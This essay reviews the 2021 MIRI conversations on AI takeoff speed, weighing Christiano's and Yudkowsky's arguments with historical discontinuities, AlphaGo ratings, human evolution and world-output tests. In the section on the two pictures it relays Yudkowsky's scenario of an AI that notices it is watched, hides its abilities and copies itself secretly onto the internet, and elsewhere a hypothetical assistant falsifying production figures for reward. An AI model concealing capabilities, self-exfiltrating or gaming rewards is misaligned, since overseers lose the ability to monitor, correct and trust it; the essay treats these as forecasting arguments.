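# The 2021 MIRI conversations on AI takeoff, and whether it matters that there will be many actors

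## The 2021 conversations and the terms they used

In the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, researchers from several organisations discussed the future of artificial intelligence online between September and November 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted the discussions. Its staff study how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. Much of the discussion concerned takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expected takeoff to begin abruptly, in a world that still looked fairly ordinary. Paul Christiano, who ran his own small research nonprofit, expected years of obvious and accelerating change to come first.

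### Format and participants

The participants typed to one another on the chat service Discord between 5 September and 27 November 2021, according to MIRI's index. Publication began on 15 November with *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), a conversation between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. MIRI announced in its 1 March 2022 newsletter that the final logs had come out the day before. The last conversation in the series is *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). MIRI then closed the series with a public question session on 2 March, naming Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Rohin Shah as the panel.

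Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the logs and posted them, using the title *2021 MIRI Conversations* on one forum. He and his helpers changed little. According to the note that opens the Ngo and Yudkowsky conversation, they corrected typos and a handful of confusing sentences, removed the names of people who preferred not to appear, and moved some messages to put answers next to their questions. The logs total nearly 200,000 words and read like chat, with people thinking aloud, misreading each other and dropping threads.

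Yudkowsky added a preface asking readers not to report any argument in the logs as his "main" one. He explained that what he says in a conversation depends on what the other person finds hard to accept, so a point may fill pages only because Ngo or Christiano got stuck on it. He preferred summaries like "in September 2021 he sketched a hypothetical where…". This is a fair request, though it also makes his position harder to identify and test.

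*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the index on another forum, lists the main speakers' employers. Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shah at the AI company DeepMind. Ngo had joined OpenAI by the time the index went up. Others, including the investor Jaan Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, joined the conversations at various points. The participants already took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, so the range of opinion is narrower than among AI researchers at large.

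Six of the logs deal mainly with takeoff and the forecasting disputes around it:

| Dates in 2021 | Speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 September | Yudkowsky, Christiano | Christiano's essay on takeoff, then a live debate |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | What each view predicts; more computing power against new designs |
| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extrapolating trends; AI's future economic effects |
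| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Whether early prototypes should have small effects; concrete predictions |
| 23 September – 2 October | Many participants | General rules for forecasting technology |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term AI predictions; how human intelligence evolved |

Most of the remaining logs concern how hard it is to make a powerful AI safe. Two also touch on politics. In one, Yudkowsky tells Ngo he expects that governments will not engage competently with AI, and in the other, Ngo, Shulman and Yudkowsky discuss whether the United States and China could coordinate.

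### Thirteen years of the same argument

Yudkowsky had been having this argument since 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson before an audience of blog readers. The blogger Scott Alexander retells this history in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected AI to spread as farming and industry had, with many inventors building on each other's tools over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought the step from human-like AI to something vastly smarter would take between a few hours and a few years. In a long 2013 paper, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", he conceded that historical analogies support contradictory conclusions, and proposed to reason instead about what happens when intelligence goes into producing more intelligence. He used the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every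 year and a half or so. He asked whether chip designers would still need a year and a half for the next generation of chips if their minds ran a million times faster than human ones. Such designers would live through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and through the whole stretch from Socrates to Alan Turing in under 21 hours. Christiano (2018) then took up the case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay of 24 February 2018 that dropped Hanson's more exotic premises, such as his expectation that the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains.

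In the log of 14 September, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section at Ngo's request, typing objections for most of five hours before Christiano arrived to answer. Yudkowsky's comments were often scathing, and he admitted at the end that he had not written them as calmly as such arguments deserve. He and Christiano then debated past midnight.

### The vocabulary

People who discuss takeoff often conflate how long it lasts with how smoothly it goes. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured its speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued more about what would come before very powerful systems. In a *continuous* takeoff, somewhat weaker systems that already have large effects precede every very powerful system by years. For example,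 an AI that could run all of the world's laboratories would come some years after one that had already taken over a good share of them. In a *discontinuous* takeoff, a system of decisive power appears, and no earlier system had a comparable effect. The participants mostly called continuous takeoff "slow" or "soft" and discontinuous takeoff "fast" or "hard".

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI improving AI, with each gain speeding up the next. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano gave the example of AI tools that double the speed of the entire field of AI research. The next doubling might then take six months, the one after it three, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …), and in theory the pace would grow without limit within that time. Some shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments would presumably interfere. Although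 Christiano argues for a *slow* takeoff, he and Yudkowsky both expect a runaway process. Yudkowsky nicknamed a very fast one "foom".

*Alignment* has a narrow sense and several looser ones. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano used the narrow one, in which an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. By this definition, an aligned assistant may still do a job badly. But if an assistant is told by its owner to raise a factory's output and falsifies the production figures because doing so earns the same reward, it is misaligned, however skilful it is. Single-system alignment is work on making one AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

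A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower everyone else; *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* requires that it be enough for "complete world domination". A company would have one if its AI could disable every army on Earth before anyone responded, but not if it merely had the best chatbot and nine tenths of the market. An outcome is *unipolar* if one AI or project ends up with this kind of overwhelming power, and *multipolar* if several hold comparable power. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe how a multipolar outcome might come about when a commercial developer licenses copies of its AI to many customers and competitors have time to bring their own systems up to the same level.

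A *pivotal act* is Yudkowsky's term for an action, probably one that needs powerful AI, that stops any later AI project from destroying the world. He explained the idea to Ngo in the first session. Once artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) becomes possible, he expected that only a few groups would have it for three months to two years at best. After that, too many people would have software that would kill everyone if someone turned it up far enough. He therefore thought one of the early groups had to use its AI to prevent this. His usual example is building self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He said this example illustrated the scale of act required, and that he had a different act in mind that would be easier to carry out safely but just as politically unacceptable.

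### The two pictures

Christiano expected AI to become useful by small steps in one field after another. Coding assistants would start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming well before anything apocalyptic happened. He expected investment to grow as AI became more useful. He guessed that in 2021 the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he thought annual spending would reach trillions before the end of the process. Once AI systems in a field matched the output of the people in it, he thought AI might take about a year to become twice as impactful, whereas a believer in abrupt takeoff would expect weeks. AI research would follow the same path until AI was doing most of it.

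The underlying argument is about incentives. Anyone able to build a system that takes over the world could have built a weaker, cheaper version earlier, and that version would already have been very valuable, so somebody would have built it. Christiano extended this reasoning in the debate, arguing that if a system exists that can "foom" in a day, then years earlier there was one that could do it in a month, and that the earlier system is the one to worry about.

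Yudkowsky expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He accepted that weaker AIs would come first but denied that they would matter much. In his view, regulation and institutional inertia already stop most modest improvements from reaching the economy. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day and then wait a long time for permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. Meanwhile, some laboratory would be working on a research prototype well ahead of anything on the market, and at some point the prototype would cross a threshold. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile going critical.

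Yudkowsky sketched one way this could go. A company uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs. The AI's successor turns out to be substantially better at the work and rebuilds itself. The excited staff give it ten times the computing power, and the result is general enough to understand that humans are watching and that it should hide what it can do. It then builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky insisted that his view did not depend on this particular story. He wanted an example of a forerunner that contains 95% of the technology but has far less than 95% of the effect. He also used concealment to show how a small gain in ability can produce a large change in conduct. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has every reason to behave well and wait, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

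MIRI's index summarises the difference in another way. In its summary, Christiano holds that the world already had AGI technology in essence, in systems like GPT-3 (OpenAI's text-generating model of 2020), and only had to scale it up over the coming decades, while Yudkowsky holds that nobody yet knew how to build AGI. This captures a real disagreement, but it makes Christiano's case look more dependent on GPT-3 than it was. In the debate he said he had no strong view on whether earlier systems would contain 90% of the final technology, but claimed that they would be able to do nearly the same things. His forecast could therefore still be right if an unforeseen invention arrived, provided that its first version was weak.

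Nor were the two men equally sure. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

### What "slow" means

Christiano's slow takeoff would still be much faster than current economic growth. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo recalls hearing him say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, which means one to ten years if the Industrial Revolution took about a century. Christiano formally defines slow takeoff as world output doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. By Astral Codex Ten's estimate, world output currently doubles about every 25 years.

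The word misleads in another way, and the two sides disagreed about what should replace it. Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff really means that AI has a larger effect on the world, and has it sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. An invented example shows how both could have a point. Suppose a believer in discontinuous takeoff expects superintelligence in 2035 with no upheaval beforehand, while a believer in continuous takeoff expects it in 2045 with upheaval from 2040. The upheaval comes sooner in the continuous scenario in Christiano's sense, because it starts five years before superintelligence instead of arriving with it. But by the calendar it comes five years later, in 2040 rather than 2035. Yudkowsky objected that people who believe in slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, and Christiano's phrasing leaves out the two camps' disagreement about that date.

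Yudkowsky's correction is right if the question is how many years remain before AI upends society, since those years are counted from the present. But Christiano's phrasing, which counts back from superintelligence, is fine for asking whether researchers and governments will gain experience with dangerous but survivable systems before the decisive ones arrive.

Alexander draws practical advice from that second count. He reasons that if takeoff is gradual, there will be time to test weaker systems and bring governments in, but no single party will control events, and economic and political competition among many will determine the outcome. If takeoff is abrupt, alignment theory has to be ready in advance, and whoever builds the first system decides the outcome. He concludes that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less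 on getting every technical detail right beforehand.

Both halves of this inference are open to doubt. Kokotajlo argued in his post that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage in a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky's abrupt scenario includes many rivals, and he wrote that if the first project holds back, "somebody else will proceed anyways to destroy the world". It is therefore unclear whether safety researchers can use a view about takeoff speed to decide between studying the goals of one system and studying the interactions among many AIs, companies and states.

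## What history shows about sudden jumps

Christiano's case for continuous takeoff assumes that the closer a technology is to completion, the more impact it already has. Yudkowsky denied that this holds in general. He wrote that an AI might contain 19 of the 20 ideas its successor needs without being 95% as intelligent, and that an AI that was 95% as intelligent might still have only a small fraction of the impact. He thought Christiano's 2018 essay relied on an unstated rule that a predecessor with 95% of the technology should have at least a tenth of the impact. He could list many cases where the rule fails but had trouble thinking of one where it clearly holds.

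He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but none was an aircraft that flew 80% slower. No weaker version of the atomic bomb came before it. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program was not accurate enough at predicting the shapes of proteins to start replacing other ways of finding them, but AlphaFold 2 was. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have not built a spaceship that can get even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

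These cases refute the rule as Yudkowsky stated it, but Christiano's argument did not depend on that version. He had claimed only that earlier systems would be able to do nearly the same things, whatever they were made of. A counterexample to his claim would be an invention that could do something important on the day it appeared, when nothing before it had come close. Bitcoin is a poor example because it began with hardly any users and grew for years, so the early Bitcoin was itself the weak forerunner. AlphaFold 2 is a better example of a jump in ability, but Yudkowsky himself said it had not yet affected the world much, which he blamed on bureaucracy. Christiano did not know what the program was good for and guessed that its value was small. He said he would be surprised if a research budget produced something worth far more than it cost, but that a tenfold return would not surprise him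 in a case someone had picked because it worked well.

### Innovation versus industry

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to this on 21 September 2021, in a log that MIRI published on 25 November. Christiano said he expected AI to develop like early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, solar panels or "basically anything else", while Yudkowsky seemed to expect something like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky suggested the real question was whether AGI is more like a single innovation or a measure of performance across a large industry. He added that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one.

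Christiano agreed that this was the difference between them. He answered that innovations rarely have big effects while they are new. They start out small, few people work on them because they are bad, and by the time they matter, a whole industry is improving them in fairly predictable steps. He thought machine learning had already reached the industrial stage. He also denied that anyone had cherry-picked the examples of smooth progress, and asked Yudkowsky for a technology other than nuclear weapons that had made the kind of jump he had in mind.

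Yudkowsky said he could just as easily point to the Wright Flyer. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important. Speed records support Christiano. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners were averaging in 1909, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of work by the research group AI Impacts. The first aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, but even if the Flyer had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have beaten the trend in ship speeds by only about six years.

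But the Atlantic record did eventually jump. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across non-stop in a converted bomber in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could cover the roughly 1,600 miles in a single flight, and by then aeroplanes were far faster than ships. Christiano can point to the sixteen years of weak aeroplanes that everyone could see, and Yudkowsky to how little anyone would have learned from watching the Atlantic record. Someone who had tracked the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump, so whether people see a jump coming depends a good deal on which measure they watch.

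The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano, who called it the outer limit of what he found plausible. Grace reports that before 1945, the power of explosives relative to the same amount of TNT had risen from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years. An early atomic bomb reached about 4,500. At the earlier rate of a fourfold gain per thousand years, that increase would have taken more than five thousand years.

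Christiano replied that the Manhattan Project had taken years and tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more before atomic bombs gave the United States much more destruction or deterrence per dollar. He also thought it no coincidence that the country that built the bomb had, by his estimate, about 35% of the world's military spending. Yudkowsky had expected such an argument. He said there must be some graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially if it measures destruction relative to the industry's total spending rather than per bomb. Grace also looked at cost and found no clear jump, although she considered the estimates very uncertain.

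Both graphs are accurate, and they are useful for different questions. Cost matters for whether investors or generals would have paid for a weaker version earlier. But a government facing an enemy with a few such bombs would care about what each one can do, and by that measure Yudkowsky is right that the bomb was a sudden jump. It is less clear that AI resembles the bomb. Grace lists four features that might explain the jump: the bomb drew on newly discovered physics, spending on research rose sharply, a bomb was already worth pursuing on a huge scale by the time scientists understood it was possible, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Yudkowsky believes that intelligence has something like a critical mass. The late discovery has no obvious counterpart in AI, because people had expected for decades that AI would be valuable.

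### How large a jump was AlphaGo?

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky repeatedly cited it as proof that expectations of smooth progress fail. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating, and on 21 September he tried to measure the jump.

He first tried measuring progress in stones, the unit of handicap in Go. Programs had been gaining about one stone a year since 1980, and in 2012 the best of them played like strong amateurs. About four years later an early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better, though he attributed one of those stones to its using more computing power during play. This is close to the old rate. Since a program at that level is only a stone or two below the best humans, he did not consider the victory over Lee much of a discontinuity. More surprisingly, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, which he called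 AlphaZero, then gained about eight more stones. He concluded that DeepMind had finished about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit of progress. He asked what a graph of chess progress would look like if it counted handicaps in pawns, and suspected that someone had searched with hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He said the obvious measure was Elo, a rating system in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to take about 76% of the points. Christiano answered that by a "stone" he meant a fixed difference in Elo, about 230 points, and that the graph he had posted dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That date shows that the trend was not picked out with hindsight, but it does not show that anyone had used the trend to predict when a program would beat the best professionals. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano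 was on record as having done so, and Christiano said he would look through his old comments.

He then redid the calculation in Elo, and the result was worse for his argument. The earlier rate of improvement was about 200 points a year, and by DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012.

- 3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress at the old rate
- 16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend, since only about five years had passed

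He subtracted at least two years from the 11 to account for better hardware during play. He also noted that ratings from games a program plays against itself tend to exaggerate differences at the top. Such a large gap needs caution because the rating formula, taken literally, implies that a program trailing by 3,200 points scores about one point in a hundred million games. These corrections brought his estimate to between seven and nine years. In a later note he settled on about ten as his best guess and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

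So Yudkowsky was right that the jump was large, and Christiano's first estimate was half his final one. They still disagreed about which system was the bigger surprise. Yudkowsky had been more surprised by the first AlphaGo than by its successor, whereas Christiano estimated that most of the excess came from the successor.

Christiano still explained the jump by saying that hardly anyone had been investing in Go, and that progress speeds up when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had been running. Chess, which had attracted far more effort, gives him some support. Yudkowsky guessed that the chess graph would rise a little faster around Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and again with DeepMind's programs. Grace found chess progress so smooth that a program four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. If the final stretch of AI research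 is as crowded as Christiano expects, a jump like the one in Go should be unlikely there. But he accepted that progress could be very fast if the field is not crowded. If AI improving AI turned out to be like AlphaZero, he said, it "would happen extremely fast".

### Apes, elephants and dinosaurs

Yudkowsky thought human evolution was the most important case because it concerns intelligence itself. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so only a modest amount of new design can separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. Yet brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans were general enough to build nuclear plants. He inferred that a small change to a mind's design can enormously widen its abilities, and that AI developers might come across such a change too. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an earlier, more cautious passage by him, which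 says the difference between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold. His view in 2021 was that hominid history shows, or "very strongly hints", that a mind can master a wide range of domains at once.

Christiano had answered this in his essay, arguing that chimpanzees are nearly useless for science or industry because evolution never selected for that kind of usefulness. A quality that isn't selected for can change abruptly as a side effect of something else. AI developers do select for usefulness, so it should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano had shown that circumstances were different and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress, without working out what curve the new circumstances would produce. The criticism is fair within limits. Christiano's point weakens the evidence for a jump in AI, but he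 has to rely on the record of other technologies for evidence of gradual progress.

On 21 September Cotra asked Yudkowsky what he would change his mind about if humans turned out to differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. He said that would be a very different world, where intelligence was less frightening. He argued that if a species could get predictably smarter by adding more of the same brain tissue, other animals should have done it long before. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as human ones, so a small increase in synapses, the connections between nerve cells, should have made them intelligent. Large dinosaurs should have become intelligent even earlier, because a bigger brain uses a smaller share of a big animal's energy. Since neither happened, he concluded, hominids must have started with better algorithms, which let them gain more from each additional synapse.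 Cotra asked whether anyone had calculated how long evolution should have taken if size were the main factor, but Yudkowsky did not have a calculation ready.

Christiano guessed that the main difference between chimpanzee and human brains was size, or the number of neurons, and that a change of niche explained why brain growth had sped up. He observed that brain size had been growing at an increasing rate in both primates and birds long before humans appeared. Since chimpanzees are also exceptionally clever compared with other animals, he thought it would be a strange coincidence if the cause of human intelligence had arisen only after the human and chimpanzee lines split. He did not see elephants as much of a problem for this view, because they need large brains to operate large bodies. He expected that clever elephants would also have evolved, perhaps within 100 million years, if primates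 had not got there first.

He extrapolated from the effect of brain size on intelligence among humans and put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, or around IQ 40. Yudkowsky objected that most people with an IQ of 40 have suffered some kind of damage and are not scaled-down humans, which makes them a poor comparison.

Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had given reasons to believe in new algorithms between dinosaurs and humans, but none yet for a major one between chimpanzees and humans. He conceded that his model did not require a major new algorithm after chimpanzees in the same way. He still expected that brain algorithms had changed a lot in the human line, but he held this view less firmly than his view about dinosaurs. He also said that, because natural selection is fairly smooth, 95% of the improvements since the dinosaurs should already have been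 present in the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. His position is consistent, because a small final improvement could still have had a huge effect. But the comparisons with elephants and dinosaurs are not evidence that it did. They support an advantage that chimpanzees share, while in the argument for a sudden jump, chimpanzees are the forerunner that had 95% of the technology and hardly any of the effect.

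Christiano also conceded that he might be lumping size together with "algorithmic improvements that are closely correlated with size in practice". By then each man allowed for some new algorithms and some scaling, and Yudkowsky said he was confused again about where they disagreed. In answer, Cotra said Christiano thinks that the major inventions come early, while the minds that have them are still weak, as in small birds and early primates, and that those minds then spend a long period growing larger and making routine adjustments. She said he thinks the same about technology, where an invention like the Wright brothers' aeroplane is terrible at first and needs a lot of work. She added that both men believed evolution and the history of technology supported their own side. Christiano said this sounded vaguely right.

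Yudkowsky suggested that if systems like GPT-3 stopped improving with scale and needed a new architecture, this would favour the view that humans differ from chimpanzees in kind. Christiano replied that the design had already changed slightly between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky did not count those changes, but he declined to say which ones he would count, because he did not want to help anyone build AGI. This makes his test hard for others to apply.

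Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this again in the autumn, in their last log. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine general intelligence as a substance, G, that brains produce. A species needs a large amount of G before it can use it to outdo specialists. Until very recently humans could not travel faster than a cheetah, so an investor in fast animals would have kept improving muscles and tendons and had no reason to copy humans. By the time humans could build cars, the contest was almost over. In the same way, because early AGI makes a mediocre robot, companies might invest heavily in specialised robots and neglect the line of research that leads to AGI.

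Christiano accepted most of the analogy but said it left out the moment he considered important, when AI can replace the people who *design* better robots. That may come well before AI makes the best robot itself. Natural selection produced cheetahs without any designers, so evolution has no comparable moment. He expected AI to be useful for research years before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky said that an AI able to replace robot designers sounded to him like the end of the world, or very close to it.

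Near the end of the conversation, Christiano claimed that a human brain in a large animal's body, once it had adapted, would beat that animal without using tools, because brains like ours are good at nearly everything. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether Christiano's view depended on it. He remarked that disagreeing about the past was more interesting and confusing than disagreeing about the future, and "perhaps productive" as well. Christiano said he would like to hear from an expert on animal intelligence.

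### Thirty-seven trends

The cases so far have an obvious weakness because one side or the other chose them. AI Impacts (2020) tried to be more systematic by examining 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct (carry electricity without resistance).

They measured each jump in years by extending the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and counting how many more years it would have taken to reach the new value. For example, if a record had been rising by one metre a year and then rose by 30 metres in a single year, the jump would be worth 29 years of extra progress. Grace called a discontinuity large if it was worth more than a century and moderate if it was worth between ten and a hundred years. She called it robust if, in her judgement, the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

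Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, and five produced moderate ones. Another 48 were ten or more years ahead of trend, but the earlier data were too irregular for her to be confident about them. Half of the large cases appear below.

| Event | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | 13 metres | 62.5 metres |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | About 1 mile | 25 miles |
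| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to TNT | About 2 | About 4,500 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York | About 14 hours | About 24 minutes |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | About 30 kelvin | Over 90 kelvin |

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Grace treats this figure as at best an upper bound on the chance that any given technology will have one, because the researchers looked for trends that people suspected of jumping, and even offered bounties for suggestions. Her rate per year is more useful. On average a trend had 0.001 such discontinuities a year, or about a 1% chance per decade, though this too is for trends chosen because they looked jumpy. The total was still higher than she had expected.

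Most of the jumps occurred in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, which gives Christiano's view some support. Of the 38 trends in the final analysis, these 16 averaged 4.6 discontinuities of any kind, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and its owners never filled its holds. If people can produce a jump by sacrificing everything else for one feature, jumps in overall value should be rarer. The evidence for this is thin, however. Only three trends tracked anything like overall value, and although none of them jumped, Grace warns that they were also the hardest to measure.

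Yudkowsky can point out that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature kept rising, to about 125 kelvin by 1988. Grace describes the link between discontinuities and changes in the rate of progress as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a sudden advance is a reason to expect more fast progress soon.

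One difficulty in applying any of this to takeoff is the choice of curve. Measured against a straight-line or exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time, but against a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Christiano expects AI to follow a hyperbola, so AI Impacts could find a discontinuity using its usual method even if AI progressed as he predicted.

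The other difficulty, which seems more serious, is scale. The base rate is for jumps worth a century of progress, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether the world would have several years of warning. An advance worth four years of progress could use up most of that warning without reaching even AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Grace did not count AlexNet, the 2012 program that convinced many researchers of the value of neural networks, as a robust discontinuity, because it was only a few years ahead of a short trend. AlphaZero, by Christiano's final estimate, would fall right on the ten-year threshold. The base rate is good evidence that century-sized jumps are uncommon but do sometimes happen, and much weaker evidence about how often jumps of three or five years happen.

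A low base rate would not have persuaded Yudkowsky either. He told Christiano that he expected AGI to be a disaster largely because he expected it to be different from earlier technologies. If it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he said, he would not be much more worried about it than about them. Examples such as bridges and explosives are therefore weak evidence against his claim. Christiano agreed that this sounded like a real difference between their views, but complained that Yudkowsky did not seem to have any short-term predictions about how AI would be different.

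## World output as a test of slow takeoff

Christiano had made a short-term forecast of his own that could be checked against economic statistics. He defined slow takeoff as world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, completing a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, and he predicted that this would happen. Similarly, he expected output to double over eight years before it doubles over two.

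Christiano used output as an indicator of other effects of AI, including large military advantages. His argument about weaker forerunners implies that AI capable of making the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year should come years before AI capable of making it grow by 100%.

### The arithmetic

If output doubles in *n* years at a steady rate, it grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 each year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
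|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 14 years | 5% |
| 23 years | 3% |

In the debate, Yudkowsky put current annual growth in world output at about 5%, and Christiano corrected this to 3–4%. Doubling output in four years would therefore require roughly five times the present growth rate. Bostrom would not have called this slow. AI Impacts lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

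Here are two invented paths, both starting from an output of 100:

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 4% | 104 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 4% | 108 |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | 4% | 112 |
| 4 | 20% | 159 | 4% | 117 |
| 5 | 30% | 207 | 5% | 123 |
| 6 | 50% | 311 | 12% | 138 |
| 7 | 100% | 622 | 300% | 550 |

Path A passes the test because output more than doubles in four years, from 116 at the end of year 2 to 311 at the end of year 6, before it doubles in one year. Path B fails because output grows by just 27% in the four years before its explosion. People on path B would still have had some warning, since growth in year 6 is already about three times normal.

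A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case that only just passes the test. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling happens when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling starts, AI output is 1/81, so the total rises from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output pushes it past a full doubling. With human output held fixed, growth in the five years would be 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Someone watching the statistics would see little in the first year and would then have perhaps three years before the one-year doubling began.

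If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI was producing only half as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about 50% in the previous four years, plus ordinary growth, so the path would fail the test even though AI output had followed a smooth exponential curve throughout. The test therefore doesn't separate speed from smoothness, and smooth progress will fail it if it is fast enough.

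The result can also depend on which year's prices statisticians use. For example, the world might spend 1% of its income on translation, and AI might make translation a hundred times more plentiful and a hundred times cheaper. Output would then almost double at the old prices, from 100 to 199, but rise by only 1% at the new prices. If the change came gradually and statisticians kept updating their prices, they would record total growth of about 5%.

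### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky thought that regulation and inertia would keep useful AI out of many industries besides medicine. Rich countries could greatly raise output by opening their borders and building houses, but they have made both illegal, and he expected them to make it illegal for AIs to build houses too. Self-driving cars that can handle 99% of situations on the road are almost worthless. They would work in new, fenced-off cities that banned other cars, but nobody was building any. Even flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because most of them have nothing to do with language. He thought an invention had to be clever enough to get around regulators altogether, as Bitcoin did and the earlier digital currency e-gold did not.

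Yudkowsky expected production bottlenecks, as well as regulation, to limit AI's effect on world output. World output is the sum of more small things than almost any other measure, and most products go through several stages of production, any of which can hold up the others. Amazon, he pointed out, cannot ship ten times as much just because its warehouses cost a tenth as much to run. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose AI makes half of what people buy much cheaper but does not change the price of the other half, and people want the two halves in fixed proportions. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the old basket costs 55% of what it did, and the world can afford 1.8 times as much. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the world still cannot quite afford twice as much. Yudkowsky therefore expected output to stay on trend until something bypassed the economy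 completely, such as an AGI building its own microscopic machinery.

Yudkowsky also said that Christiano had misdescribed his side. In his essay, Christiano wrote that believers in fast takeoff expect growth to go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky instead expected everybody to die before growth reached 3,000%. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system within days as the first one-year doubling of world output. On that reading, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, a conclusion he considered massively overdetermined.

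Yudkowsky also asked what kind of AI could produce a four-year doubling. It would have to be general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to improve itself and end the world. Companies would have to adopt it quickly, and then nobody could build anything more general during the four years of the doubling. Yudkowsky asked why nobody would build the full version in that time. This is a good question if there is a sharp line between the two kinds of AI. Christiano doubted that there was one, since he expected AI to improve steadily until it could do its own research.

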